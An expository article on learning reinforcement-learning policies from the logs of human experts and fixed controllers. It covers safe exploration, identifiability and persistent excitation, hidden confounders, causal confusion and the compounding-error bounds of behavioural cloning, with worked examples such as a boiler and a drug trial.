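# Learning policies from the logs of human experts and fixed controllers instead of from trial and error

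## Learning a policy from another controller's logs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the results of actions. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) described it as the problem of an agent that must learn behaviour "through trial-and-error interactions with a dynamic environment". A trial in a simulator uses computing time, but a trial on a boiler, a patient or a helicopter can damage equipment or injure someone, so researchers have looked for existing experience to learn from. Plants, hospitals and robot laboratories often keep records, or logs, of what their operators and automatic controllers did and what happened next. A learner can use these logs before it makes any trials of its own, and in some settings instead of making any.

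### States, actions and returns

The usual vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent is the learner and decision maker, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent observes a state, which describes the current situation, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a number that grades the immediate result, and observes a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). Policies range from a thermostat's, which fits on one line, to an experienced nurse's, which nobody could write down in full.

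An episode is a run of decisions with a beginning and an end, and its horizon, T, is the number of decisions in it. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1. Sutton and Barto illustrate all this with blackjack. One game is one episode. The state consists of the player's current sum, the dealer's visible card and whether the player holds an ace that can count as 11, which makes 200 states. The actions are to take another card ("hit") or to stop ("stick"). The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with nothing before the end and no discount, so that the return is simply the result of the game. "Stick on 20 or 21, otherwise hit" is a policy. The value of a state under that policy is the return a player can expect from there, and the simplest way to estimate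 it is to play many games by the rule and average the results.

### On-policy, off-policy and offline learning

Plain averaging works when the games come from the policy under study, but they often come from a different one. Sutton and Barto call the policy under study the target policy, π, and the policy that produced the data the behaviour policy, b. On-policy methods evaluate or improve the policy that makes the decisions, while off-policy methods evaluate or improve a different one. In an example from the chapter *Monte Carlo Methods*, the behaviour policy hits or sticks at random with equal probability, while the target policy is again to stick only on 20 or 21. After 1,000 random games, both estimators that Sutton and Barto tried came close to the value of one particular hand under the target policy. Off-policy learning requires what they call coverage, which means that the behaviour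 policy must at least occasionally take every action that the target policy would take.

The same chapter briefly mentions that off-policy methods, which separate the two policies, can often learn from "a conventional non-learning controller, or from a human expert". Sutton and Barto draw no conclusion about safety from this, but it means an untrained program doesn't have to control the equipment to collect data, because a thermostat rule or a trained operator can make the decisions instead. Sutton and Barto also warn that off-policy methods need more concepts and notation, often have greater variance, and converge more slowly.

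An off-policy method may still explore. Q-learning, for example, keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state, and it ordinarily acts while it learns. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) distinguish the classic off-policy setting from the offline one. In the classic setting, the agent stores its experience in a buffer, and each new version of the policy adds to it. The data are "off" the current policy only because earlier versions of the same learner produced most of them. In offline reinforcement learning, some other policy, possibly an unknown one, produces the log once. Training then runs without any contact with the environment, and the learned policy first acts after training ends. Levine and colleagues add that many common methods that can handle off-policy data often fail when trained only on a fixed log.

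Practitioners still have reasons to learn offline. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) list training from the fixed logs of an external behaviour policy among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems. They point out that robots generally come with logs from human remote control or simple controllers, and that learning from these logs takes up no robot time. They add that exploratory actions on a real system "are rarely without consequence", so learners have to be cautious, and the data they collect are less informative because they cover very little of what the system could do.

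### Why trial and error is dangerous even with the right reward

A well-chosen reward does not guarantee safety during training. If explosions carry a large penalty, the learner will avoid them once it has found out which actions lead to them, but a learner that starts without this knowledge may have to cause an explosion to get it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents by cause: the designer wrote down the wrong objective, the objective is right but impractical to check often, or the objective is right but the learner causes harm by acting on too little information. Unsafe exploration belongs to the third group. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Its reward function may penalize a short circuit heavily, but this does not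 prevent the first one, because the robot has not yet learned that the action leads to the penalty.

Amodei and colleagues describe exploration as taking actions that do not look best on current information but that teach the agent something. Such actions are inherently risky because the agent does not understand their consequences well. Common exploration rules do nothing to reduce this danger. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action a small fraction of the time, and R-max treats whatever the learner has not yet tried as promising. Amodei and colleagues suspect that more sophisticated schemes, which follow one exploratory plan over many steps, could do more harm than random actions, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan gets further than one acting at random. Engineers often deal with the danger by hard-coding an override, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it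 comes too near the ground. This is reasonable when the designers can list everything that might go wrong, which they probably cannot do for a system running a power grid.

A little prior knowledge can help a lot, however. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. They outline six ways to make exploration safer, including simulation, human checks, confinement to regions known to be safe, and demonstrations, which are the closest to buying the book. With expert records of near-optimal behaviour, the learner may be able to skip exploration altogether. Otherwise, the records can supply a baseline policy, and designers can limit how far later exploration strays from it. These proposals come from a research agenda that does not test them experimentally, and they assume that the expert was good.

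A mathematical result suggests that the difficulty will not disappear as learners improve. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes an ergodic environment, one in which a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is recoverable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They considered agents guaranteed, in any environment that a computer could simulate, to eventually approach the best performance possible from their current position. Even an agent stuck in a trap satisfies this guarantee, since no policy does any better from inside the trap. They proved that an agent with the strong form of the guarantee nevertheless ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Incapacitated here means permanently unable to get itself destroyed, which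 for a capable agent in the real world implies a large loss of ability.

The proof has two steps. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely often. Then it ignores the possibility that one more try would bring maximal reward for ever. An environment that works this way is computable and matches everything the agent has seen, so an agent with the guarantee cannot ignore it, and must try everything again and again without end. Now suppose that one of these courses of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to nothing as n grows. The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, that near-maximal reward for ever is not on offer there. (For agents with a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over time, the conclusion is slightly weaker.)

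The theorem rules out a learner that is certain both to find the best policy in every environment and to avoid ruin in dangerous ones. It concerns infinite time and gives a plant engineer no estimate of how soon the damage would come. It also doesn't apply to a learner that gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy. Cohen and colleagues work through an example of a Bayesian agent that at some point judges further exploration not worth the expected loss and stops, and they find its behaviour reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never testing it. To be sure of avoiding ruin, a learner must leave some actions untried or rely on someone who already knows better to try them.

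Cohen and colleagues describe an idealised agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor, human or machine. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. Its safety depends on the mentor, and they acknowledge that leaving exploration to the mentor would be pointless if one could not trust the mentor to avoid the feared outcome.

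### Learners that watched first

This idea was used in practice before the theory was developed. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, Smart and Kaelbling (2002) first had a supplied control program or a person with a joystick drive the robot while the learning program recorded states, actions and rewards. The learned policy then took over. They did this more to speed up learning than to make it safer. The robot received a reward only at the end of a corridor, and a learner that starts with random movements takes a very long time to get there even once. When they simulated such a learner in the corridor, it took slightly over two hours at best to reach the first reward, about as long as the real robot's entire training. In a simulation of a second task, driving to a target point in the open, fewer than one run in five from the real robot's starting distance reached the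 target within a week of simulated time.

In the corridor, after 30 runs under a simple hand-written controller, the learned policy was significantly faster than the best run it had observed. After 35 more runs with the learned policy in charge, it matched the best that one of the researchers could do with the joystick. When a person drove sloppily in phase one, the learner improved faster than it had with the hand-written controller, which Smart and Kaelbling attribute to the greater variety of the data. They stress that the program uses the trajectories as experience to estimate which actions lead to reward, rather than imitating them.

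Three details suggest that this way of learning still carried some risk, although they matter little with a slow robot in a corridor. Performance dipped just after each switch to phase two because the learned policy began to meet situations that were not in the examples. Smart and Kaelbling also deliberately varied a setting of the software controller between runs to widen the range of experience, so the log included some exploration. And every five runs, even in phase one, they let the learned policy drive the robot to measure its performance.

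It matters for a helicopter, which is where Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, began. The best theoretical methods of the time, the E³ family, deliberately steered a system towards whatever they had modelled poorly. On a helicopter that means crashes, and in a chemical plant, as Abbeel and Ng observe, it may well mean an explosion. They proposed a loop without any explicit exploration:

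1. A teacher demonstrates the task, and the learner records the states and actions.
2. From all the data so far, the learner fits a model of the system's dynamics, that is, of how each action changes the state, and computes a policy that is near-optimal in that model.
3. The learner runs this policy on the real system. If it does about as well as the teacher, the procedure stops. If not, the new data join the old and the loop returns to step 2.

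They proved that, with high probability, the loop ends after a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the problem, with a policy at most a chosen margin worse than the teacher's. Enough demonstrations make the model accurate about the teacher's policy. The computed policy performs at least roughly as well as the teacher's in the model, so if it does clearly worse in reality, the model must be wrong about some of the states and actions that the computed policy led to. The failed test provides data on those states and actions, and this can happen only a limited number of times before the model has no serious errors left.

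The proof assumes that everything except the dynamics is known in advance, including the reward function. It also assumes either that there are finitely many states and actions or that the next state is a linear function of the action and of known features of the current state, plus noise. In the finite case, the number of demonstrations shown to be sufficient grows with the cube of the number of states and the fifth power of the horizon, which is far too many for most real tasks. Poor demonstrations are enough if they pass through the good parts of the state space, but the guarantee is only relative to the teacher's performance.

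The learner still acts on the real system, running a new policy each round, and the argument relies on information from these policies' failures. Abbeel and Ng's theorem bounds the number of failures but not the physical damage each one can do. They expect policies that try to perform well to be gentler than policies that try to explore, and they report that none of the many dozens of policies they had flown jerked the helicopter about in the way that caused their first crash. In that crash, a human pilot exploring the helicopter's limits moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head came apart in mid-air.

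### A boiler and its log

The issues are easier to keep apart on a small invented case. A boiler is at each decision in one of two states, normal or high pressure. The available actions are to hold (leave the firing rate alone), to push (raise it) and to vent (release steam). A fixed controller, one that does not learn, has run the boiler for a long time and left a log. Its behaviour policy is this:

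| State | Hold | Push | Vent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 5% | never |
| High pressure | never | never | always |

Suppose somebody wants a better policy for the boiler and has only the log to learn from. Three questions then need separate answers.

Whether the data was safe to collect depends on what the behaviour policy did while the logs were being recorded. The boiler controller vented every time the pressure rose, which looks prudent. The helicopter pilot's crash shows that collecting data can be unsafe even with a human at the controls.

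Whether learning from the log works is a statistical question about how well the log matches the target policy. The log contains some pushes in the normal state, so it provides at least a little evidence about a policy that pushes more often there. It contains no evidence about holding or pushing at high pressure, however many years it covers.

Whether the resulting policy is safe depends on what it does in the states it helps bring about once it is running. A policy that pushes more in the normal state may bring the boiler to high pressure more often than the old controller did. If it also holds at high pressure instead of venting, nobody has seen how this boiler responds.

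A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. For example, a controller that chose among the three actions at random, regardless of pressure, would produce a far more informative log, but it would be too dangerous to run on the boiler.

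## What the logs of fixed controllers and human experts contain and omit

### Fixed controllers

PID controllers dominate in holding temperatures, pressures and flows at their setpoints in process plants, according to *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025). A PID controller adds up three terms, which depend on the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. At each step, a model-predictive controller (MPC) uses a model of the plant to find the sequence of inputs that minimizes an objective function over the next several steps. It applies the first input, then repeats the calculation at the next step.

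A fixed controller always produces the same action when given the same sensor readings and internal memory. An engineer who has the program can therefore work out the probability of every logged action exactly, and it is usually 1 for the action taken and 0 for the rest. The engineer also has a complete list of what the controller could react to, because somebody had to connect each sensor. That list includes the internal memory. If the log of a PID controller leaves out the accumulated error, the same temperature will seem to lead to different valve positions for no reason.

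The drawback is that the log has no examples of actions the controller never takes. The boiler log contains no example of holding at high pressure, and a fully deterministic controller leaves gaps like this in every state. These gaps are easier to overlook when the actions are numbers rather than a choice of three, because a log with thousands of different input values looks varied.

### Two plants with identical logs

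Take an invented plant with one state, x, the deviation of a temperature from its setpoint. An input u changes the heating, and the deviation at the next step is

x' = ax + bu + noise

Here a describes how much of the deviation carries over by itself, and b how strongly the input acts. (This b is a coefficient of the plant and has nothing to do with the behaviour policy b.) A fixed controller with a gain of 0.7 has always applied u = −0.7x. Substituting this into the equation gives

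x' = (a − 0.7b)x + noise

so an analyst can recover a − 0.7b from the log but not a and b separately. Two very different plants fit equally well:

| | Plant P: a = 1.2, b = 1 | Plant Q: a = −0.2, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| a − 0.7b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Next deviation after x = 10, u = −7 | 12 − 7 = 5 | −2 + 7 = 5 |
| x multiplied at each step by, if the gain is 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Deviation 20 steps after x = 10, if the gain is 0.1 | about 67 | practically 0 |

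With the same noise, the two plants produce identical logs under the old controller. But heating warms plant P and cools plant Q, and without control P is unstable while Q is stable. Lowering the gain to 0.1 to save energy will work on Q but lose control of P. A longer log does not help tell the plants apart, because the ratio of input to state is the same in every row.

Any plant with a = 0.5 + 0.7b fits this log. Under a new gain k, such a plant multiplies the deviation by 0.5 + b(0.7 − k) at each step. Only the old gain, 0.7, keeps this factor below 1 in size for every possible b. If the engineers know from outside the log that b lies between −1 and 1, any gain between 0.2 and 1.2 is stable. If they know b exactly, the log also determines a. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) proves more generally that if the effect of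 the inputs is known and the states vary enough, the rest of a linear plant can be determined.

The same ambiguity affects linear plants of any size. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), a survey, shows that the plant's own dynamics cannot be separated from the effect of its inputs in data logged under a fixed rule of the form u = Kx. It also shows that this matters when looking for a better controller, because plants with the same log generally have different optimal controllers. In the example, the gain that removes a deviation in one step is 1.2 for plant P and 0.2 for plant Q, and each of these gains puts the other plant on the edge of instability. *Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems* (2017) notes that the plant remains ambiguous even when the feedback gain is known exactly. Knowing a fixed controller's action probabilities therefore does not resolve the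 ambiguity.

### Persistent excitation

In control engineering, a condition called persistent excitation removes the ambiguity. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines it using a matrix whose columns are the overlapping windows of length L in a record of inputs. The input is persistently exciting of order L if this matrix has full row rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Informally, the inputs must keep changing in ways that no fixed linear formula relating neighbouring inputs can reproduce.

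If the plant is linear and free of noise, and the inputs can influence every part of its state, a sufficiently exciting input guarantees a simpler property of the log. In a table with one row for each input and each state variable, no row is a weighted sum of the others. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) points out that this can be checked directly when the log records the full state. For one input and one state variable, three time steps may be enough. The log of u = −0.7x fails the check because the row of inputs is −0.7 times the row of states. On a noisy plant, the inputs and states should be checked together. Noise disturbs the state and the controller passes the disturbance on to the input, so the inputs alone can look sufficiently exciting even though the state still determines them.

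A small deliberate variation in the controller's output distinguishes the two plants. Suppose the controller adds +1 or −1 to its usual input according to a coin toss, so that at x = 10 it applies either −6 or −8. Ignoring noise, an input of −6 takes plant P to 6 and plant Q to 4, while an input of −8 takes P to 4 and Q to 6.

The variation can be much smaller if the log is long. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the coin toss adds only ±0.1, the standard error of the estimate of b after N steps is roughly 10/√N. After 100 steps the standard error is 1, which is too large to distinguish b = 1 from b = −1 reliably, but after 10,000 steps it is 0.1. The coin toss raises the variance of the temperature by only 1%. A controller that learns as it runs can reduce the variation as its estimates improve. For the standard linear problem, *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* reports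 that it is best to shrink the standard deviation of the added variation in proportion to t^(−1/4), where t is the number of steps so far.

*Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) supports adding a test signal while the ordinary controller keeps running the system. It proves that data from the running control loop are informative enough to identify a common class of linear models if the signal is bounded, switches among a few set values, and excites the system enough.

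A simulation by Hafshejani and Faradonbeh (2026), in *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization*, suggests that longer observation helps more than stronger inputs. They applied random inputs to a model of an unstable chemical reactor, estimated its dynamics from the resulting data, designed a controller from the estimate, and counted how often it failed to stabilise the true model. The failure probability fell exponentially with total observation time, but stronger inputs brought diminishing returns, because large inputs dominate the state and the two become hard to tell apart. By their formula, doubling the observation time squares the failure probability, while doubling the input variance from 10 to 20 raises it only to the power of about 1.3. They also found that poor knowledge of a part of the reactor that settles by itself did little harm to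 stabilisation, so a log need not be equally informative about everything. The simulated reactor had no controller during data collection, and its state could grow to around ten billion within ten seconds, which no real reactor could withstand.

Some logs contain enough variation even though nobody added random inputs. Schoellig and colleagues describe persistent excitation as sufficient but not necessary, and they note that safety limits may prevent engineers from exciting a plant freely. They also describe an extension in which several recordings can be rich enough together even if none is alone. In the example above, a single retuning of the controller from 0.7 to 0.5 would be enough. The deviation would then shrink at each step to 0.7 of its previous size on plant P and to 0.3 on plant Q. An analyst can use this difference only if the log records when the retuning happened. However much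 the input varies, a single experiment cannot identify the whole plant if some component of its motion was absent at the start and no input affects it, according to *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026).

Even an unvaried deterministic controller can supply useful data if its rule is more complex than a fixed multiple of the state. In mpcrl's *Off-policy Q-learning*, a worked example from the documentation of a software library, all the training data come from simulated runs of a non-learning MPC with a wrong model of the plant. The learned controller's average cost in testing fell from about 1,130 after ten training episodes to about 420 after eighty. This is probably partly because an MPC responds differently near its operating limits, so its inputs are not simply proportional to the state. The learner also began with the structure of an MPC and only had to adjust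 its parameters. The script does not test the controller that supplied the data, so the falling cost shows progress in training but not an improvement on that controller.

### Human experts

Human operators often provide the variation that fixed controllers lack. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, describe continuous-process plants where a handful of experts manually carry out start-ups and product changeovers, using know-how that is difficult to document. In polymer plants, some operators deliberately overshoot a setpoint to shorten a changeover and waste less product, at the risk of breaking a safety limit. Logs of their work may well cover more actions than a fixed controller's logs, including some that should not be repeated.

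But no program lists the action probabilities. Durkin and colleagues treat the behaviour policy as unknown, and as possibly any combination of manual operation and supervisory control. An analyst has to estimate it from how often the operators took each action in similar states, and this goes wrong when the log mixes people with different habits. Suppose one boiler operator pushes in half of all normal-state decisions, a colleague never pushes, and they work equal shifts. The push rate in the pooled log is 25%, which matches neither operator's rate. If every decision had a 25% chance of a push, the chance of ten pushes in ten decisions would be about one in a million. The true chance for a randomly chosen shift is about one in 2,000, or 512 times as high. Methods that reweight logged episodes multiply probabilities in this way, so small errors in each probability can combine into a very large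 error over an episode.

In hospitals it can also be unclear which decision led to which outcome. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that a treatment's effects may appear hours or months later, by which time other clinicians may have made further decisions.

### Hidden confounders

A hidden confounder is something that the operator saw and acted on, that also affects the outcome, and that is missing from the log. Imagine a clinician who can tell at the bedside how ill each patient is and gives a powerful drug mostly to the sickest. In these invented figures for 200 patients, the drug lowers the death rate in both groups:

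| Patients | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 90 | 36 (40%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Mildly ill | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 110 | 37 (34%) | 90 | 14 (16%) |

If the log omits severity, only the last row remains, and treated patients seem to die twice as often as untreated ones. A learner that treats this difference as the drug's effect will stop treating people. About 70 of these patients would then die, compared with 51 under the clinician and about 45 if everybody received the drug. Logging more patients would reduce the random error in the comparison, but not the bias from omitting severity.

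Recording severity solves the problem in this case, because the learner can then compare patients who are equally ill. Randomisation helps when nobody knows what the log is missing. In a randomised trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so treatment cannot depend on severity, whether or not anyone recorded it. The random ±0.1 in the controller's output worked for the same reason. Ordinary human variation is a weaker substitute, since people usually have reasons for departing from their habits, and those reasons may also affect the outcome.

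Logs of fixed controllers are safer in this respect. A controller cannot hear a pump rattling or notice that a patient looks grey. It acts only on its inputs and memory, so a log that includes all of these contains everything that influenced its choices. In a plant run by hand, much of the know-how that Durkin and colleagues describe may concern signs like a rattling pump.

### Causal confusion

A learner can also go wrong when the log includes everything the expert reacted to. In this setting, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes, the learner does not know which of the recorded variables caused the expert's actions. The usual example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program trained to copy the driver from camera images that include the dashboard may learn to brake because the light is on.

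Suppose a driver brakes five times in 1,000 images, for 20 images each time, and the brake light lags the pedal by one image. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first image of each braking and the first image after it, so it makes 10 errors and is 99% accurate on these images. But a program that drives by this rule never brakes, because the light stays off until the program brakes.

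De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, called the problem "causal misidentification" and reported evidence of it in natural imitation tasks. Their remedy trains policies under many different assumptions about which variables matter, then uses targeted interventions to find the right assumption. They tested it only in simpler, synthetic settings, and it needs access to the environment, which someone with only a log does not have.

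Later researchers tried to deal with misleading cues using less access to the expert or the environment. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a common case in which the misleading cue is the previous action, which a learner can often infer from recent observations. Because the cue is known in advance, the remedy can be simpler and needs no interaction with the environment during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) masks confusing observations without further questions to the expert, but someone must be able to vary the system's starting state. It was tested on two small simulated control tasks.

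Researchers were still working on this problem in 2025. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in every demonstration. *GABRIL* (2025) uses the human demonstrator's recorded gaze to steer the learner towards what mattered. Using gaze also improved an earlier method that randomly masks whole objects in the image. Gaze is a useful hint about what the expert used, although people can look at things that do not influence them.

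*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) describes a failure that occurs when an expert acts on knowledge missing from the log and a model mistakes its own actions for evidence of what the expert knew. Suppose one patient in five is allergic to a standard drug, and the clinician knows which patients these are from phone calls that never reach the record. The clinician gives them an alternative at every dose. A model trained to continue such records correctly learns that the first dose is the alternative in 20% of cases, and that every later dose is the same drug as the first.

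When the model prescribes by itself, it picks the alternative for a random fifth of patients. At the second dose, it treats its own earlier choice as evidence of whether the patient is allergic, just as it would treat a clinician's choice. It therefore repeats the standard drug with complete confidence for four out of five allergic patients. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about hidden facts. The model's estimate of the chance of an allergy then stays at 20% after the first dose and changes only with new observations, such as a rash.

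### What a log should record

Many of these problems are easier to prevent when setting up the log than to fix later. A usable log should include at least the following.

- **Action probabilities.** A controller that varies its output should log the probability of the action it took, or the random amount it added. The log should also give the controller's settings and the date of every change to them. For human decisions, it should identify the operator, so that an analyst can estimate each person's habits separately.
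- **The operator's inputs.** For a fixed controller these are all its sensor readings and its internal memory. For a person, they include what was on the display, and a short note of the reason whenever the action was unusual. The note may be the only trace of a rattling pump.
- **Overrides.** Schoellig and colleagues describe safety filters, which can be added to any controller to keep it within its limits. Operators also step in by hand. In both cases the log should hold the action proposed, the action carried out, and who or what made the change. If a filter turns a push into a hold and the log records only the push, a learner will credit pushing with the calm that followed.
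- **Near misses.** Alarms, emergency shutdowns and abandoned runs belong in the log, even though they spoil the averages. Accidents are rare, so these records may be the only ones that show how the system behaves close to its limits.

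## Copying the logged behaviour

Behavioural cloning, the most direct way to use an expert's log, trains a program to do what the expert did. It needs only the states and the actions that the expert took in them, without a reward function or a record of outcomes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it as the dominant way to learn from demonstrations without further contact with the expert.

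### From the log to a policy in use

Suppose a log records a person driving a car, with one camera image and one steering angle every tenth of a second. Cloning the driver's behaviour takes four steps.

1. The engineer cuts the log into pairs, each made up of a state (the image) and the action that goes with it (the angle). An hour of driving gives 36,000 of these examples.
2. The engineer chooses a family of candidate policies, such as all possible settings of a neural network, and a loss, which is a number measuring how far a candidate's actions are from the logged ones.
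3. A training program searches the family for a candidate with a low loss. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that teaches a network to label photographs.
4. The trained policy takes over the steering, and from then on its own actions determine which images it receives.

The choice of loss affects what the copy does. The boiler controller pushes in 5% of its normal-state decisions and otherwise holds. If the loss counts mismatches, the best copy always holds, because it is wrong on only 5% of the examples, while a policy that pushes at random 5% of the time is wrong on 9.5%. The logarithmic loss adds up ln(1/π(a|s)) over the examples. It is infinite for a policy that never pushes, because that policy gives the logged pushes zero probability, and lowest for one that pushes 5% of the time. For numerical actions such as steering angles, engineers often use the squared difference,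 which is lowest at the average of the logged actions. If half the drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that outputs the average steers straight at it.

The first three steps treat the examples as independent draws from a fixed pool, but in the fourth, each image depends on the network's earlier steering. Suppose the driver always kept within 10 centimetres of the lane centre. On one image the network steers slightly too far to the right, and a moment later the car is 30 centimetres off centre. The log contains no images from that position. The network still produces a steering angle, which may be good, but training never tested it. If the angle is wrong, the next image will be even less like those in the log.

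### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau foresaw this problem before he had trained a network on human driving. His small network, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes training it on 1,200 artificial road images in which the van's position relative to the road centre varied. Each image was labelled with the turn that would bring the van back to the centre a short distance ahead, so the examples included recovery. The network drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood in sunny autumn weather. Pomerleau hoped to train it next on real images while a person drove, but he warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also needed examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

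Pomerleau's later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes the version that learned from a human driver. The driver steered down the middle of the road, so the camera never recorded a recovery from being off-centre. Pomerleau created the missing examples with software that shifted each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, as if the van were up to 1.75 metres out of place. The software also adjusted the driver's steering direction to match each shift.

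Training on a long straight stretch also made the network lose its ability to take curves. Pomerleau therefore kept a pool of 200 examples. Each new batch of 15 replaced the ten that the network handled best and five others chosen at random. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

The shifted images worked because Pomerleau could use geometry alone to calculate what the camera would see from one metre to the left and how the steering should change. The same approach doesn't work for a chemical reactor, because nobody can calculate how an experienced operator would handle a condition they have never let the reactor reach.

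### Why errors compound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the damage from such mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon. To sketch the argument, let each of T decisions carry a penalty between 0 and 1, and let ε be the copy's average error rate on the states that the expert visits.

- Until its first mistake, the copy has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is therefore still in the expert's states, where the error rate ε applies.
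- The chance of at least one mistake in T decisions is at most Tε.
- After a mistake, the copy may be in states unlike any in the log. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining decision, which adds up to at most T.
- The expected excess cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

If each mistake affected only the decision where it occurred, the excess would be Tε. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1, while the worst case is 10.

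Some problems reach the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which the copy's total cost is (1 − εT) times the expert's, plus T²ε. A policy has this cost if it goes wrong at the first decision in a share εT of the episodes and never recovers. With the figures above, it loses all 100 points in one episode out of ten. If the first mistake is equally likely at every decision, the excess is about 5. They also give a formula for a sequence-prediction task, which corresponds to a mistake making every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With the same figures, this formula gives about 4.7 wrong outputs.

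Whether mistakes compound depends largely on whether they are recoverable. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If ε is the copy's error rate on the states it visits, the excess cost is at most uTε. On a wide, empty road u is small, and on a cliff road it may be as large as T. But a log of the expert's driving isn't enough to measure ε. To measure it, their method, DAgger, lets the copy act and asks the expert to label the states the copy reaches.

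### When the horizon stops mattering

The T² bound gave cloning a reputation for being unsuited to long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that this is partly undeserved. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss and proved that, for a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where J is the expected total reward, π* the expert's policy and π̂ the copy, R the largest total reward that an episode can bring, |Π| the number of candidate policies, and n the number of logged episodes. The horizon does not appear. If an episode earns a single point for success, R is 1 and the length of the task makes no difference. If every decision can earn a point, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T but not T².

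The idea is to count episodes instead of decisions. Suppose there are a million deterministic candidate policies, including the expert's, and we discard every candidate that ever disagrees with the log. A candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in at least 1% of episodes survives 2,000 logged episodes with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most 0.2%, regardless of how many decisions each episode contains. A copy that departs from the expert in fewer than 1% of episodes can lose at most the whole reward in those episodes, so its average loss is less than 1% of R. The logarithmic loss extends this reasoning to policies that give probabilities.

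This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, who take the error rate per decision as given, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how much a learner can learn from a fixed number of episodes. Longer episodes give the learner more chances to make a mistake, but they also contain more examples, and under the right conditions the two effects cancel.

This result requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert. The learner must also use the same policy at every step, as it does when one network makes all the decisions. If it needs a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| grows with T, and with a reward at every step, the number of episodes needed again grows with T². An expert who randomises is harder to copy, and with a reward at every step, the number of episodes needed can also grow with T².

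The bound is also proportional to R. If one accident at a plant costs as much as ten years of production, R has to include that cost, and a 1% chance of departing from the expert may be far too high.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using an expert they had trained by reinforcement learning. The cloned policy's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow as they lengthened the task. They accept that cloned policies probably become unstable in practice, and say current theory is too coarse to explain why.

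### Small errors in continuous actions

The kind of action may explain much of this. A program that chooses among hold, push and vent can match the expert exactly in most episodes, but one that sets a valve to a real number almost never can. It makes a "mistake" at almost every step, so a bound based on the chance of any mistake is useless. Performance depends instead on whether small errors grow or fade. A deviation of 0.001 that grows by 10% per step reaches about 14 after 100 steps, while one that shrinks by 10% per step practically disappears.

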